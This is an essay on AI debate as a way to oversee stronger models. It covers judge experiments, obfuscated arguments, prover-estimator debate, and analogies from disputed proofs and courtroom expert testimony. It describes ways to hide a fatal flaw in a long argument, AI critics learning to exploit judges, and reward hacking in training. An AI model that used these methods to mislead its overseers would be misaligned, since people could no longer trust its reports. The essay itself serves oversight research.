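Parrish and colleagues' human judges also did best when they saw extracts without arguments. Most of the benefit in these experiments may therefore come from two opponents selecting evidence for the judge, while their reasoning adds little or even does harm. This fits a survey by Khan and colleagues, in which 81% of judges said they relied mostly on quotations. But none of these experiments measured how human judges did with arguments that contained no quotations.

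*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine kinds of question, using AI models as judges. On questions about a text that the judge couldn't see, debate usually beat answering without help. But every judge was more accurate when it read the text than when it read a debate about it. Debate is therefore most useful when the evidence, such as the published research on a medical question, is too long for the reader to go through and a trustworthy tool can confirm quotations from it.

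### Debates without a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues also used questions in mathematics, science and logic, where the judge and the debaters had the same information. Judges were still more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but little or no more accurate than when they answered alone. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, reading a debate made it less accurate on these questions.

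Consultancy is a weak baseline, because an adviser assigned the wrong answer half the time can easily do more harm than good. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. It chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of question. Judges accepted most of its answers, including the wrong ones. When the adviser faced an opponent, judges rejected many more of its wrong answers but also more of its right ones, the same trade-off that Si and colleagues found.

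In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposes an answer and a critic assesses it, so the critic acts more like a checker than an advocate. This setup also avoids making the consultant argue for answers it doesn't believe. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate helped in the first paper only when the debaters could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could.

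Human judges may gain more, because they know less than current models about many subjects. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after a consultancy. The gain from debate was largest, at 15.2%, for people who already held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and so were less likely to need correcting.

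Carro and colleagues tested a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. Each participant judged one question, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported early research. The debaters had three turns of up to 100 words each and no source text to quote.

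People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. In a separate group, accuracy barely changed after consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs.

The main result is weaker than it looks. The percentages imply that about 92 people read debates in this comparison, so their final accuracy was only about 1.5 standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. They also began almost nine points below 50%, so accuracy would have risen by that much if the debates had only made everyone doubt their first answer and guess again.

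Another group read debates before discussing them with other people, and reading the debates raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%. Across this group and the first, accuracy after reading a debate was 61.3%, which is hard to explain by chance. Current AI debates therefore seem to give people some useful information even without verified quotations, but much less than the 88% accuracy in Khan and colleagues' experiment might suggest. That experiment used different questions and debaters, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of quotations alone.

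People's confidence after a debate also helped indicate whether they were right. Those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. Discussing the debate with others did not improve average accuracy, perhaps because people had already heard the main points on both sides.

Among AI judges, debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A weak judge may be more accurate if it keeps its first answer than if it considers arguments it can't assess. Companies that replace human judges with small models to save money could therefore lose the benefit of debate.

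### Whether the truth is easier to defend

Khan and colleagues found that debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer, and that this advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive overall. Judges were more accurate with better debaters but less accurate with better consultants, who argue without an opponent. This suggests that training for persuasion could raise or lower judges' accuracy depending on whether there is an opponent. Kenton and colleagues also found that the right answer was easier to defend, but in their study this advantage did not consistently grow as debaters improved.

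These experiments used models that companies had already trained to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending wrong answers. Verified quotations also favour the correct answer, because a story usually contains more evidence for what happened in it than for what didn't.

More recent evidence suggests that the advantage of arguing for the truth can disappear when people know little about a subject. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models tried to change people's answers in conversation, with no opponent. When people were unsure of their answer, true and false arguments were equally persuasive. False arguments did worse than true ones only when people were already confident of the truth. This advantage was also smaller for AI than for human persuaders, and it might shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive. An opponent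 might restore the advantage by supplying facts that the reader lacks, but only if the reader can tell that those facts are true.

Training for debate may also change how models argue. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares debate with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads two one-sided arguments by models that trained without an opponent. When each side had only one turn and could not reply, the two formats looked the same to the judge. Judges were equally accurate in both formats before the models were trained, but more accurate in debate afterwards. Training against an opponent seems to have taught the models to write arguments that help a judge, even when no one can reply.

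Carro and colleagues cite two experiments from 2026 that used debate to train models. In one, models trained with debate were less likely to exploit flaws in their reward than models trained on ordinary AI feedback. In the other, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Having an opponent makes the judge harder to exploit but doesn't prevent it, because a debater can win by misleading the judge about its opponent's argument as well as by defending its own.

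The debater with the right answer must also be able to find its opponent's mistake. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that the original proposal assumed an honest debater could carry out exponentially many steps. The paper gives rules under which an honest debater can always succeed with far fewer steps, even if its opponent uses exponentially many. This guarantee applies to a formal model of debate. In an ordinary argument, a debater may know that its opponent's conclusion is false without being able to say which step is wrong.

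## Arguments whose flaws cannot be found within a realistic budget

Suppose an AI supports a conclusion with 1,000 steps, all of which have to be true, and exactly one is false. A reader who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the false one, and would have to check 900 for a 90% chance. The argument can fail without any step looking suspicious. If each step is 99.9% likely to be true, independently of the others, the chance that all 1,000 are true is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Raising that to 90% would require each step to be about 99.99% likely to be true.

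Random checks work better when an argument's conclusion can hold despite a few mistakes. An argument might have 1,000 steps and a conclusion that fails only if at least 100 of them are false. If the conclusion does fail, a reader who checks 20 steps at random has at least an 88% chance of finding a false one.

When a single mistake is fatal, a debate helps only if the opponent can find the false step.

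### Debates about physics

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. To qualify, judges had to answer five reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

At first, dishonest debaters could avoid precise answers or use a word in one sense and later claim to have meant another. To stop this, the researchers required debaters to make definite claims and focused each round on one disputed claim. They also let a debater question an opponent's teammate who had seen the debate only up to the statement in question. If the opponent later changed the meaning of a word, their answers would be inconsistent with the teammate's.

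Even after these changes, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments and give examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaw without checking every step, because the early steps gave no clue about which half of the argument contained it.

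Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is too hard to factorise. A quick test can show that such a number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to call it prime can pick a suitable number X and make two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't say which. Someone who could reliably tell, for any X, whether there was a factor below X could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, and about 1,000 answers would be enough.

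Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find, so nobody should expect to locate the error. In the physics debates, the dishonest arguments looked much more like honest ones.

### Hiding a flaw without knowing where it is

The person who builds an obfuscated argument doesn't need to know where its flaw is. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe from formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks another claim, A, that neither side can settle, and asserts "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". In formal logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Because F is false, the if-then statement is false if A is true, and the first assertion is false if A is false. Exactly one of the two assertions is false, but nobody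 can tell which without settling A.

The debater can then split each assertion in the same way, using a new uncertain claim each time. This gives four assertions, of which exactly one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024. Even a reader who could settle any assertion, and who checked 20 at random, would have about a 2% chance of finding the false one.

In the physics arguments, the debater repeatedly chose a supporting claim that would probably be true if their answer was right and had about a 50% chance of being true if that answer was wrong. After enough repetitions, they were either defending something true or had made enough false assumptions to support almost any answer.

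An expert can know that an argument's conclusion is wrong without being able to find the error. For example, a physicist who sees plans for a perpetual motion machine knows from the conservation of energy that it can't work. But if the inventor has calculated the forces on 200 moving parts, the physicist still doesn't know which calculation is wrong. Barnes and Christiano expect the same difficulty with AI systems that learn useful concepts from data. Such a system may recognise a right answer quickly without being able to find the mistake in a long argument that doesn't use those concepts.

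### What it means when nobody finds a flaw

The judge of such a debate sees a long argument and a critic who insists it is wrong somewhere. The critic could be honestly attacking a false argument or dishonestly attacking a true one. Checking a few steps is unlikely to show the judge which, because those steps will almost certainly all be right even if the argument is false.

A critic's failure to find a flaw in an argument is weak evidence that the argument is sound if the critic would probably have missed the flaw anyway. If a critic can find the flaw in only 2% of false arguments, a judge who is 50% confident in a conclusion should become only 50.5% confident when the critic finds none. Similarly, an AI's failure to factorise 8,629 is good evidence that the number is prime, but the same AI's failure to factorise RSA-2048 is almost no evidence that RSA-2048 is prime.

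Judges can't solve the problem by rejecting every argument that a critic doubts, because a dishonest critic could then defeat any true argument that was long enough. *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in which one AI proposed solutions to competition mathematics problems and another criticised them in front of a weaker AI judge. The solutions improved during training, but the judge rejected more and more of the correct ones.

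The critic had learned to condemn solutions harshly whether or not they were right, with phrases such as "not sufficient as a proof". In one version, it began by agreeing with the solution and attacked it only in the final turn, when the other AI could no longer reply. A stronger judge also began to reject correct solutions more often, though the change was slower. The published curves come from one set of training runs, so their exact shape means little.

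### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided obfuscated arguments in their 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate by requiring one debater to write out the whole argument. In its simplest form, the method has three steps:

1. One AI writes out every step of its argument, in steps small enough for a person to judge.
2. The other AI reads them all and names one that it says is wrong.
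3. A person checks only that step.

With a 1,000-step argument, the second AI checks every step and the person checks one. The theory assumes that both AIs can accurately predict how people would judge each step, so the second AI can find any false one. The amount of human judgement needed therefore doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

People don't always agree about a step, so a second version of the method uses probabilities. Suppose an AI is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and it leaves out a study because the methods have a clear flaw. It has to say how likely a person is to agree about the flaw, for example 75%. If the other AI objects, the question goes to a group of people. The first AI wins if close to 75% of them agree, and otherwise it loses.

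The guarantee for this version depends on a number K, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to people's judgements. If the chance that people would say yes changes by at most one percentage point at each step, the chance of reaching the conclusion changes by at most K points. The number of human answers needed grows with the square of K. When all 1,000 steps have to be true, K can be as high as about 1,000, and the guarantee would then need a million times as many answers as when K is 1.

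Even with a K of 1, the published rules would require roughly 20 million answers to settle one dispute, because they call for measuring people's opinion to within a fraction of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues were proving that the number of answers doesn't depend on the argument's length, so they didn't need to make it small. Anyone who used the method would have to collect fewer answers and accept a weaker guarantee.

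The larger difficulty is writing out the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that an AI's own reasoning may be short while the version people can judge is too long for the AI to produce. Human experts have the same problem. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident of many more answers than they could prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time.

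*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies whether one AI without an opponent can give similar guarantees for arguments that depend on human judgement. Neither approach covers cases where the full argument is too long to write down.

### Giving each step a probability

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a method that explores only part of a long argument. One AI, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, doesn't have to find a flaw and only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. For a yes-or-no question, the debate goes as follows:

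1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the right answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each possible combination of true and false subclaims. These probabilities imply a new probability for the original claim.
4. The prover picks one subclaim and repeats steps 2 and 3 with it.
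5. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges one small claim.

The prover scores points by predicting how the estimator's probabilities will change. On average, its score in each round is:

score = (1/ρᵏ) × s × (new probability − old probability)

Here s is 1 if the prover's answer is "too low", −1 if it is "too high" and 0 if it is "about right". k is the number of rounds left, and ρ is a setting that makes later rounds count for more. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces the new probability. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if the estimator's first probability favours its answer. The estimator's objective is to keep the prover's total as low as possible.

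Suppose the estimator gives a claim a 60% chance, and the prover marks this as too low. If the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims then imply 90%, its estimates are inconsistent in the direction the prover predicted, and the prover scores 0.3, multiplied by the weight for that round.

This leaves a dishonest prover with very little to gain from hiding a flaw that it can't find itself. Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, nine true and one false, and neither AI knows which one is false. The estimator can consistently say that the whole claim is false and that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true, because exactly one is false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimator's 90% is only 10 points too low. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point.

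An honest prover can do better. If the estimator gives a true answer a low probability, it can keep giving low probabilities until a person judges a small claim and contradicts the estimator. It can also raise its probabilities partway through, but the honest prover will have predicted this by saying "too low". Later rounds count enough to make up for any points the prover lost earlier.

### What the theorem guarantees

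Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results about a debate with d rounds of splitting:

- If an honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable, it can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that limits its average to P/ρ^(d+1) plus a small margin, where P is the share of questions the prover answers correctly.

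An honest prover can therefore get more reward than one that often gives wrong answers, and training that reaches the right equilibrium should favour correct answers. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but not exponentially more as the questions get longer. Each extra subclaim in a split multiplies the computing power the estimator needs by at least eight, so the prover can use only a few at a time.

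The guarantee covers average scores, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate. The theorem also shows only that a good estimator exists. The proof constructs one with a procedure that requires the true answers, which nobody has when the questions are hard, so training would have to find such an estimator some other way.

### Stable and unstable arguments

An argument is stable if small errors in the subclaims can't cause a large error in the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, for every ε and however the errors are related.

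Suppose a conclusion depends on three subclaims, all of them true. If all three are necessary, one error overturns the conclusion. An estimator that judges one subclaim false at random in each case is wrong about each subclaim only a third of the time but always wrong about the conclusion, so ρ has to be 3. If any two subclaims are enough, the estimator has to judge two of them false each time to get the conclusion wrong. It is then wrong about each subclaim two-thirds of the time, so ρ can be 1.5.

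The difference grows with every round. The figures below are for six rounds in which the prover splits each claim into three, ending with 729 small claims.

| Argument | ρ | Honest prover's guaranteed average score | Debates needed for a useful training signal, very roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three subclaims are necessary in each split | 3 | 1/2,187 | 729 |
| Any two of the three are enough | 1.5 | 1/17 | 11 |

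When every subclaim is necessary, the method has no clear advantage over checking the 729 small claims at random. Developers could set ρ to 3 and accept that the process takes longer. If they set it to 1.5 to save time, an honest prover may lose with a true argument whose subclaims are all necessary.

Conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence are often stable. If 60 of 90 studies found that a drug works, 15 of those 60 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needed all 90 studies to be right, ρ would be 90.

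The stability condition excludes most long mathematical proofs, because one false step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims and their new method for less exact ones. The condition also seems to exclude many of the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano tried to write. Those arguments were long, and judges often had to be at least 99% confident of a step to side with the honest debater. The new method could stop a dishonest debater from winning with an obfuscated argument, but the honest debater would still need a more robust argument to win.

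An error in the theorem itself went unnoticed in an earlier preprint. According to a July 2026 revision, the mistake came from defining stability with conditional probabilities (how likely one subclaim is, given the others) instead of the probability of each subclaim separately. Three researchers who were not among the original authors found and corrected the mistake, and became co-authors.

### Attempts to train models this way

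*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested prover-estimator debate using two copies of a Llama model of about 1 billion parameters. The models debated answers to questions about long passages, and larger models judged the final claims. The paper reports that training consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. The models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into debates that conveyed no information.

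Guan and Hou argue that the models' small size doesn't fully explain the failure, because a strategy can be best in theory and still hard to learn. This is a gap in the theory, but their experiment is a weak test of it. The theorem assumes a prover that can answer every subclaim, which is demanding for such a small model. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed even to give a valid probability. Guan and Hou also trained it to match the larger models' verdicts instead of using the original method's scores.

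Training with ordinary debate has gone better on mathematics problems with known answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model trained directly on an AI judge's approval kept scoring higher even after its accuracy began to fall, but with debate, accuracy rose along with the scores. Obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct for problems like these, because a critic can read a short solution line by line.

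### A proof that exhausted its referees

Mathematicians have long had to decide what to do with arguments too long to check. The Kepler conjecture is that no way of packing equal balls fills more space than the pyramid greengrocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof in 1998. According to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009), it consisted of a long mathematical text and three major pieces of computer code.

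The journal's referees worked on the proof for years. They found no serious flaw, and reported that they were 99% certain it was right but could not check all the calculations. The journal published the proof without claiming that the referees had verified all of it.

In January 2003, Hales announced a project to write a formal proof. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) describes the result, produced by a large international collaboration. A computer can check the main statement in about five hours, though that statement relies on three larger calculations.

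The referees ran out of time, but nobody seriously disputed what the steps of the proof meant, so Hales and his colleagues could translate them into a form that a computer could check. This took more than a decade, but it spared later readers from repeating the referees' work.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko discussed proofs of this kind in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). Three years earlier, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Tymoczko called a proof surveyable if a mathematician can read and check all of it. He argued that Appel and Haken's proof was not surveyable, so people who accepted it were relying partly on a computer experiment.

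Tymoczko was right that readers of a computer-assisted proof need evidence that the computer works properly. They can get some by rerunning the calculation with different programs on different machines. Critics can reply that mathematicians also take many long handwritten proofs on trust, and that a computer makes fewer slips than a tired referee, but neither point removes the need for this evidence.

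### A proof that experts still dispute

The abc conjecture is about whole numbers a, b and c that share no factors and satisfy a + b = c. Roughly, it is the claim that c is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide the three numbers. For example, in 5 + 27 = 32, those primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30.

Shinichi Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, released a long proof of the abc conjecture in August 2012. *easy as abc* (2022) recounts that workshops in 2015 and 2016 did not persuade other mathematicians to accept it. According to Slashdot's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture*, the mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that people were reluctant to say the proof had a problem because they couldn't point to a definite error. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, noted that nobody outside Mochizuki's circle would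 say, even privately, that they were confident the proof was complete.

For about six years, mathematicians were therefore in much the same position as the judge of an obfuscated argument. Nobody had found the flaw, but most of them still didn't accept the proof. They waited for independent experts who could follow it and explain why it worked.

In March 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. In *Why abc is still a conjecture*, Scholze and Stix concluded that there was no proof and that small changes could not repair the argument. They objected to the reasoning behind Corollary 3.12, in the third of Mochizuki's four papers. Mochizuki and Hoshi denied that there was a gap.

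A journal published the proof in 2021. *Latest on abc* notes that Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor and that Scholze had not changed his mind. *ABC is Still a Conjecture* says most mathematicians have since lost interest, while a small group, mainly in Kyoto and Nottingham, still defends the proof.

The disputed step has been identified, but the two sides still disagree about whether it is a mistake. Debate methods assume that someone can judge the small claim that a debate ends on. Here, few people know enough to judge this step, and the experts who have studied it most closely contradict one another.

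Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, disagrees with both sides. Joshi (2024), a paper marked as work in progress, claims to complete Mochizuki's proof. *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (Joshi, 2025) explains that the proof compares many versions of a mathematical structure, so it has to show that different versions exist. Joshi argues that Mochizuki never defined the structure precisely enough to show this, and that Scholze and Stix were wrong to conclude that different versions can't exist.

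A person can read Mochizuki's papers from beginning to end, unlike the calculations in the proof of the Kepler conjecture, but mathematicians still disagree about what the disputed step means. A formal proof could show whether the step follows, but someone would first have to define the structures precisely enough for a computer to check. If Joshi is right, Mochizuki's papers don't contain such a definition.

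## How courts screen expert testimony that jurors cannot verify

A court has to reach a verdict even when experts disagree and the case depends on chemistry or statistics that no juror has studied. Expert witnesses explain these subjects, but jurors who need the explanation usually can't tell whether it is right.

Jurors who cannot verify an expert's testimony may judge the expert instead. In *Complex Scientific Testimony* (1996), Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel showed mock jurors a videotaped trial in which two scientists disagreed about whether PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, could have caused someone's illness. A highly qualified expert was more persuasive than a less qualified one when the testimony was complicated, but credentials made little difference when it was simple.

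Lawyers also choose which experts the jury hears. Suppose 90% of experts would support a claim if it were true, and 10% if it were false. Support from one expert picked at random should raise a juror's confidence in the claim from 50% to 90%. But a lawyer who can ask 20 experts, each judging independently, will find at least one to support a false claim about 88% of the time. If jurors know only that the lawyer found a supporting expert, their confidence should rise from 50% to just 53%.

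In the United States, a judge can decide whether an expert's testimony is good enough for the jury to hear. The test judges use has changed several times.

### The American tests

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a man on trial for murder wanted the jury to hear from a scientist who had used his blood pressure to test whether he was lying. His lawyer also offered to have the test repeated in front of the jury, which would have shown jurors his blood pressure but not whether it rose because he was lying. The trial judge refused both, and a federal appeals court agreed. It ruled that expert testimony must rest on a method generally accepted in its field, and that physiologists and psychologists had not yet accepted this one.

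Under this test, judges don't have to understand the science. But the result depends on whom they ask, since people who earn their living from a technique usually accept it. The test also keeps out sound new methods until other experts accept them.

New York and some other states still use the general acceptance test, but the Supreme Court replaced it for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused their children's birth defects. The manufacturer's expert reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none found that the drug caused birth defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal and laboratory experiments, the drug's chemical structure, and an unpublished reanalysis of earlier studies.

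The lower courts had rejected the families' experts because the field didn't generally accept their methods. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975, had replaced the Frye test and made judges responsible for deciding whether scientific testimony was reliable. It suggested five questions:

- Can anyone test the theory or technique, and has anyone done so?
- Has it gone through peer review and publication?
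- How often does it give wrong answers?
- Are there standards that control its use?
- Does the relevant field generally accept it?

The court told judges to consider experts' methods, not their conclusions. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, doubted judges could do this. He wrote that he didn't know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on its "falsifiability" (whether evidence could prove it wrong), and suspected some federal judges wouldn't either.

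An appeals court reconsidered the case in 1995 and again rejected the families' experts. It asked whether they had done their research independently or for the lawsuit, a question similar to Yudkowsky's about arguments written after the conclusion. The court also required the families to show that Bendectin had probably caused the defects, and evidence of a slightly higher risk would not be enough. If a defect affects 2 in 1,000 babies without a drug and 3 in 1,000 with it, then on a simple calculation the drug accounts for only a third of the cases among babies exposed to it. The drug accounts for more than half of those cases only if it more than doubles the risk.

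Four years after *Daubert*, the U.S. Supreme Court's *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997) gave judges more room to examine experts' conclusions. Robert Joiner had developed lung cancer after working with PCBs, and his experts testified that the chemicals can promote cancer. They relied partly on four studies of workers. Two of the studies found extra lung cancers but did not attribute them to PCBs. The third concerned a type of mineral oil, and the workers in the fourth had been exposed to many other possible causes of cancer.

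The U.S. Supreme Court held that judges don't have to admit an opinion connected to the data "only by the ipse dixit of the expert", meaning the expert's bare word. A judge may find that the gap between the data and the opinion is too great. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes in *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Exclusion of Expert Opinion Based on Unjustified Analogy* (2022) that this ruling softened Daubert's instruction to look only at methods.

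Justice John Paul Stevens objected to rejecting such studies one at a time, because scientists often combine pieces of evidence that are weak on their own. For example, four independent studies with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 5, which should raise confidence from 50% to 84%. But combining studies this way works only if each one is evidence about PCBs, which was doubtful for the one about mineral oil.

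The decision also limited appeals. The Environmental Law Reporter's *General Elec. Co. v. Joiner* explains that higher courts ask only whether the trial judge abused their discretion. Two judges can therefore make opposite decisions about the same expert, and both can stand.

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended *Daubert* from scientists to all experts. A tyre burst on the Carmichael family's minivan, killing one passenger, and an engineer blamed a defect. His own rule treated a burst tyre as defective unless it showed at least two of four signs of misuse, such as extra wear on its shoulders. This tyre showed some of each sign, but he judged them too slight to count. He reached his conclusion from photographs and inspected the tyre only on the morning of his first deposition (questioning under oath before trial).

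The tyre was about five years old and badly worn in places. The engineer couldn't tell from inspecting it whether it had travelled more than 10,000 miles or more than 50,000, yet he claimed he could rule out misuse by looking at smaller differences. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony. It said that judges may choose whichever of Daubert's questions suit the subject, and that experts must be as careful in court as in their ordinary work.

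Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the lawyer offering an expert must show that the testimony will help the jury, is based on enough facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. According to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), the rule changed again in 2023 because many courts had been letting jurors decide whether experts met these requirements. The rule now states that the judge must find it more likely than not that they do.

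### Methods and conclusions

The tests give a judge several things to examine, but few of them let a juror examine the expert's conclusion.

| Question for the judge | Main source | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Do others in the field accept the method? | Frye, Daubert | Other experts' opinion of the method |
| Has it gone through peer review? | Daubert | Reviewers' opinion of the research |
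| Has anyone tested it? | Daubert | The method |
| How often is it wrong? | Daubert | The method's past conclusions |
| Are there standards for using it? | Daubert | The method |
| Do the data support the opinion? | Joiner, Rule 702 | The step from the data to this conclusion |
| Did the expert use the method properly here? | Kumho Tire, Rule 702 | The work behind this conclusion |

The last two questions come closest to checking the conclusion, but the judge answers them, often in a hearing that jurors don't attend. If the judge then allows the expert to testify, jurors may take this as approval.

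Jurors can use the error rate without understanding the method. Someone who knows nothing about chemistry can still weigh a drug test result if told that the test wrongly reports a drug in 1 sample out of 50. The error rate helps jurors decide how much to trust a result, but they cannot tell from it whether the laboratory made a mistake with this sample.

### A multiplication that misled an English court

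English judges had less detailed guidance in 1999, when Sally Clark was tried for murdering her two baby sons. The paediatrician Roy Meadow testified that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was about 1 in 73 million. He got this figure by squaring 1 in 8,543, an estimate of the chance of one cot death.

The multiplication is correct, so a juror with a calculator would have found nothing wrong. But multiplying the probabilities is valid only if a second cot death in a family is no more likely than the first, and shared genes or surroundings could make it more likely. Jurors also needed to know how rare it is for a mother to murder two babies. The mathematician Ray Hill (2004), in *Multiple Sudden Infant Deaths*, estimated that double cot deaths were between 4.5 and 9 times as common as double murders.

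The jury convicted Clark. The Court of Appeal freed her in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results that pointed to an infection in one of the boys. The court also criticised the use of the 1 in 73 million statistic. Neither the verdict nor the appeal shows how much the statistic influenced the jury, which had also heard medical evidence.

In *Expert Evidence in Criminal Proceedings in England and Wales* (2011), the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed that Parliament enact a reliability test. The government declined, but instructions issued to judges in 2014 list factors to consider, including the quality of the expert's data and how much uncertainty the method leaves. English judges can therefore ask much the same questions as American judges, though under a looser test.

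In civil cases, which rarely have juries, English courts can order both sides to share one expert. This stops each side from searching for someone who agrees with it. But if that expert is wrong, there may be nobody in court who can explain why.

### What judges and jurors notice

Rehnquist's doubts about judges had some basis. In *Asking the Gatekeepers*, Sophia Gatowski and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges across the United States. Most supported the judge's role in screening experts, but few could explain all of Daubert's criteria. The researchers judged that 82% clearly understood general acceptance and 71% understood peer review, but only 6% understood falsifiability and 4% understood error rates, the two criteria that bear most directly on whether a method works. Some judges may have understood more than they could explain by telephone.

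In *The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science* (2000), Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff gave 144 Florida judges descriptions of a sexual harassment case and a study that an expert wanted to present. The study was sound in some versions and had a serious flaw, such as a missing control group, in others. Only 17% of the judges said they would admit the study, and the flaws made no reliable difference to that decision. Rejecting nearly every study would keep out sound research along with flawed research.

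Jurors did slightly better in *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias in Psychological Science?* (McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez, 2009). The researchers gave 248 jury-eligible people a child abuse case in which an expert described a study of children's memory. People rated the study lower when it had no control group. They did not notice when the groups differed in a way other than the one being studied, or when the experimenter's expectations could have influenced the results.

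In Daubert, the Supreme Court relied on cross-examination and opposing evidence to expose weak testimony that a judge had admitted. Experiments give limited support for this approach. In *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors About Unreliable Expert Evidence* (2008), Levett and Kovera had mock jurors read about a trial in which the defence expert's research was either sound or flawed. An opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of the testimony whether the research was sound or flawed, even when the opponent explained the flaw. By the measure used for AI answers, jurors became less accepting of the testimony but no better at telling sound research from flawed research.

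Cross-examination can work better when the flaw is simple. Austin and Kovera (2015) found in *Cross-Examination Educates Jurors About Missing Control Groups in Scientific Evidence* that questions about the missing control group helped mock jurors tell a flawed study from a sound one. But the lawyer has to know about the flaw, and a lawyer who can't afford an expert may not. These experiments used shortened trials, whereas real jurors have longer to think and can discuss the testimony with each other.

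The choice of test may matter less than how judges apply it. In *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon (2005) studied how often defendants moved lawsuits from state courts to federal courts, which use Daubert. If Daubert were much stricter than Frye, defendants should have moved cases more often in states that kept Frye than in states that adopted Daubert. Cheng and Yoon found no sign of this. How often defendants move cases is an indirect measure, but lawyers with money at stake have good reason to notice a real difference between the tests.

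### Forensic methods without error rates

Judges allowed experts to testify about bite marks, hairs, bullets and fingerprints for decades before anyone properly measured how often the experts were wrong. The National Research Council, part of the national science academies, reviewed these methods in *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009) and concluded that only DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to connect evidence to a particular person consistently and with high certainty.

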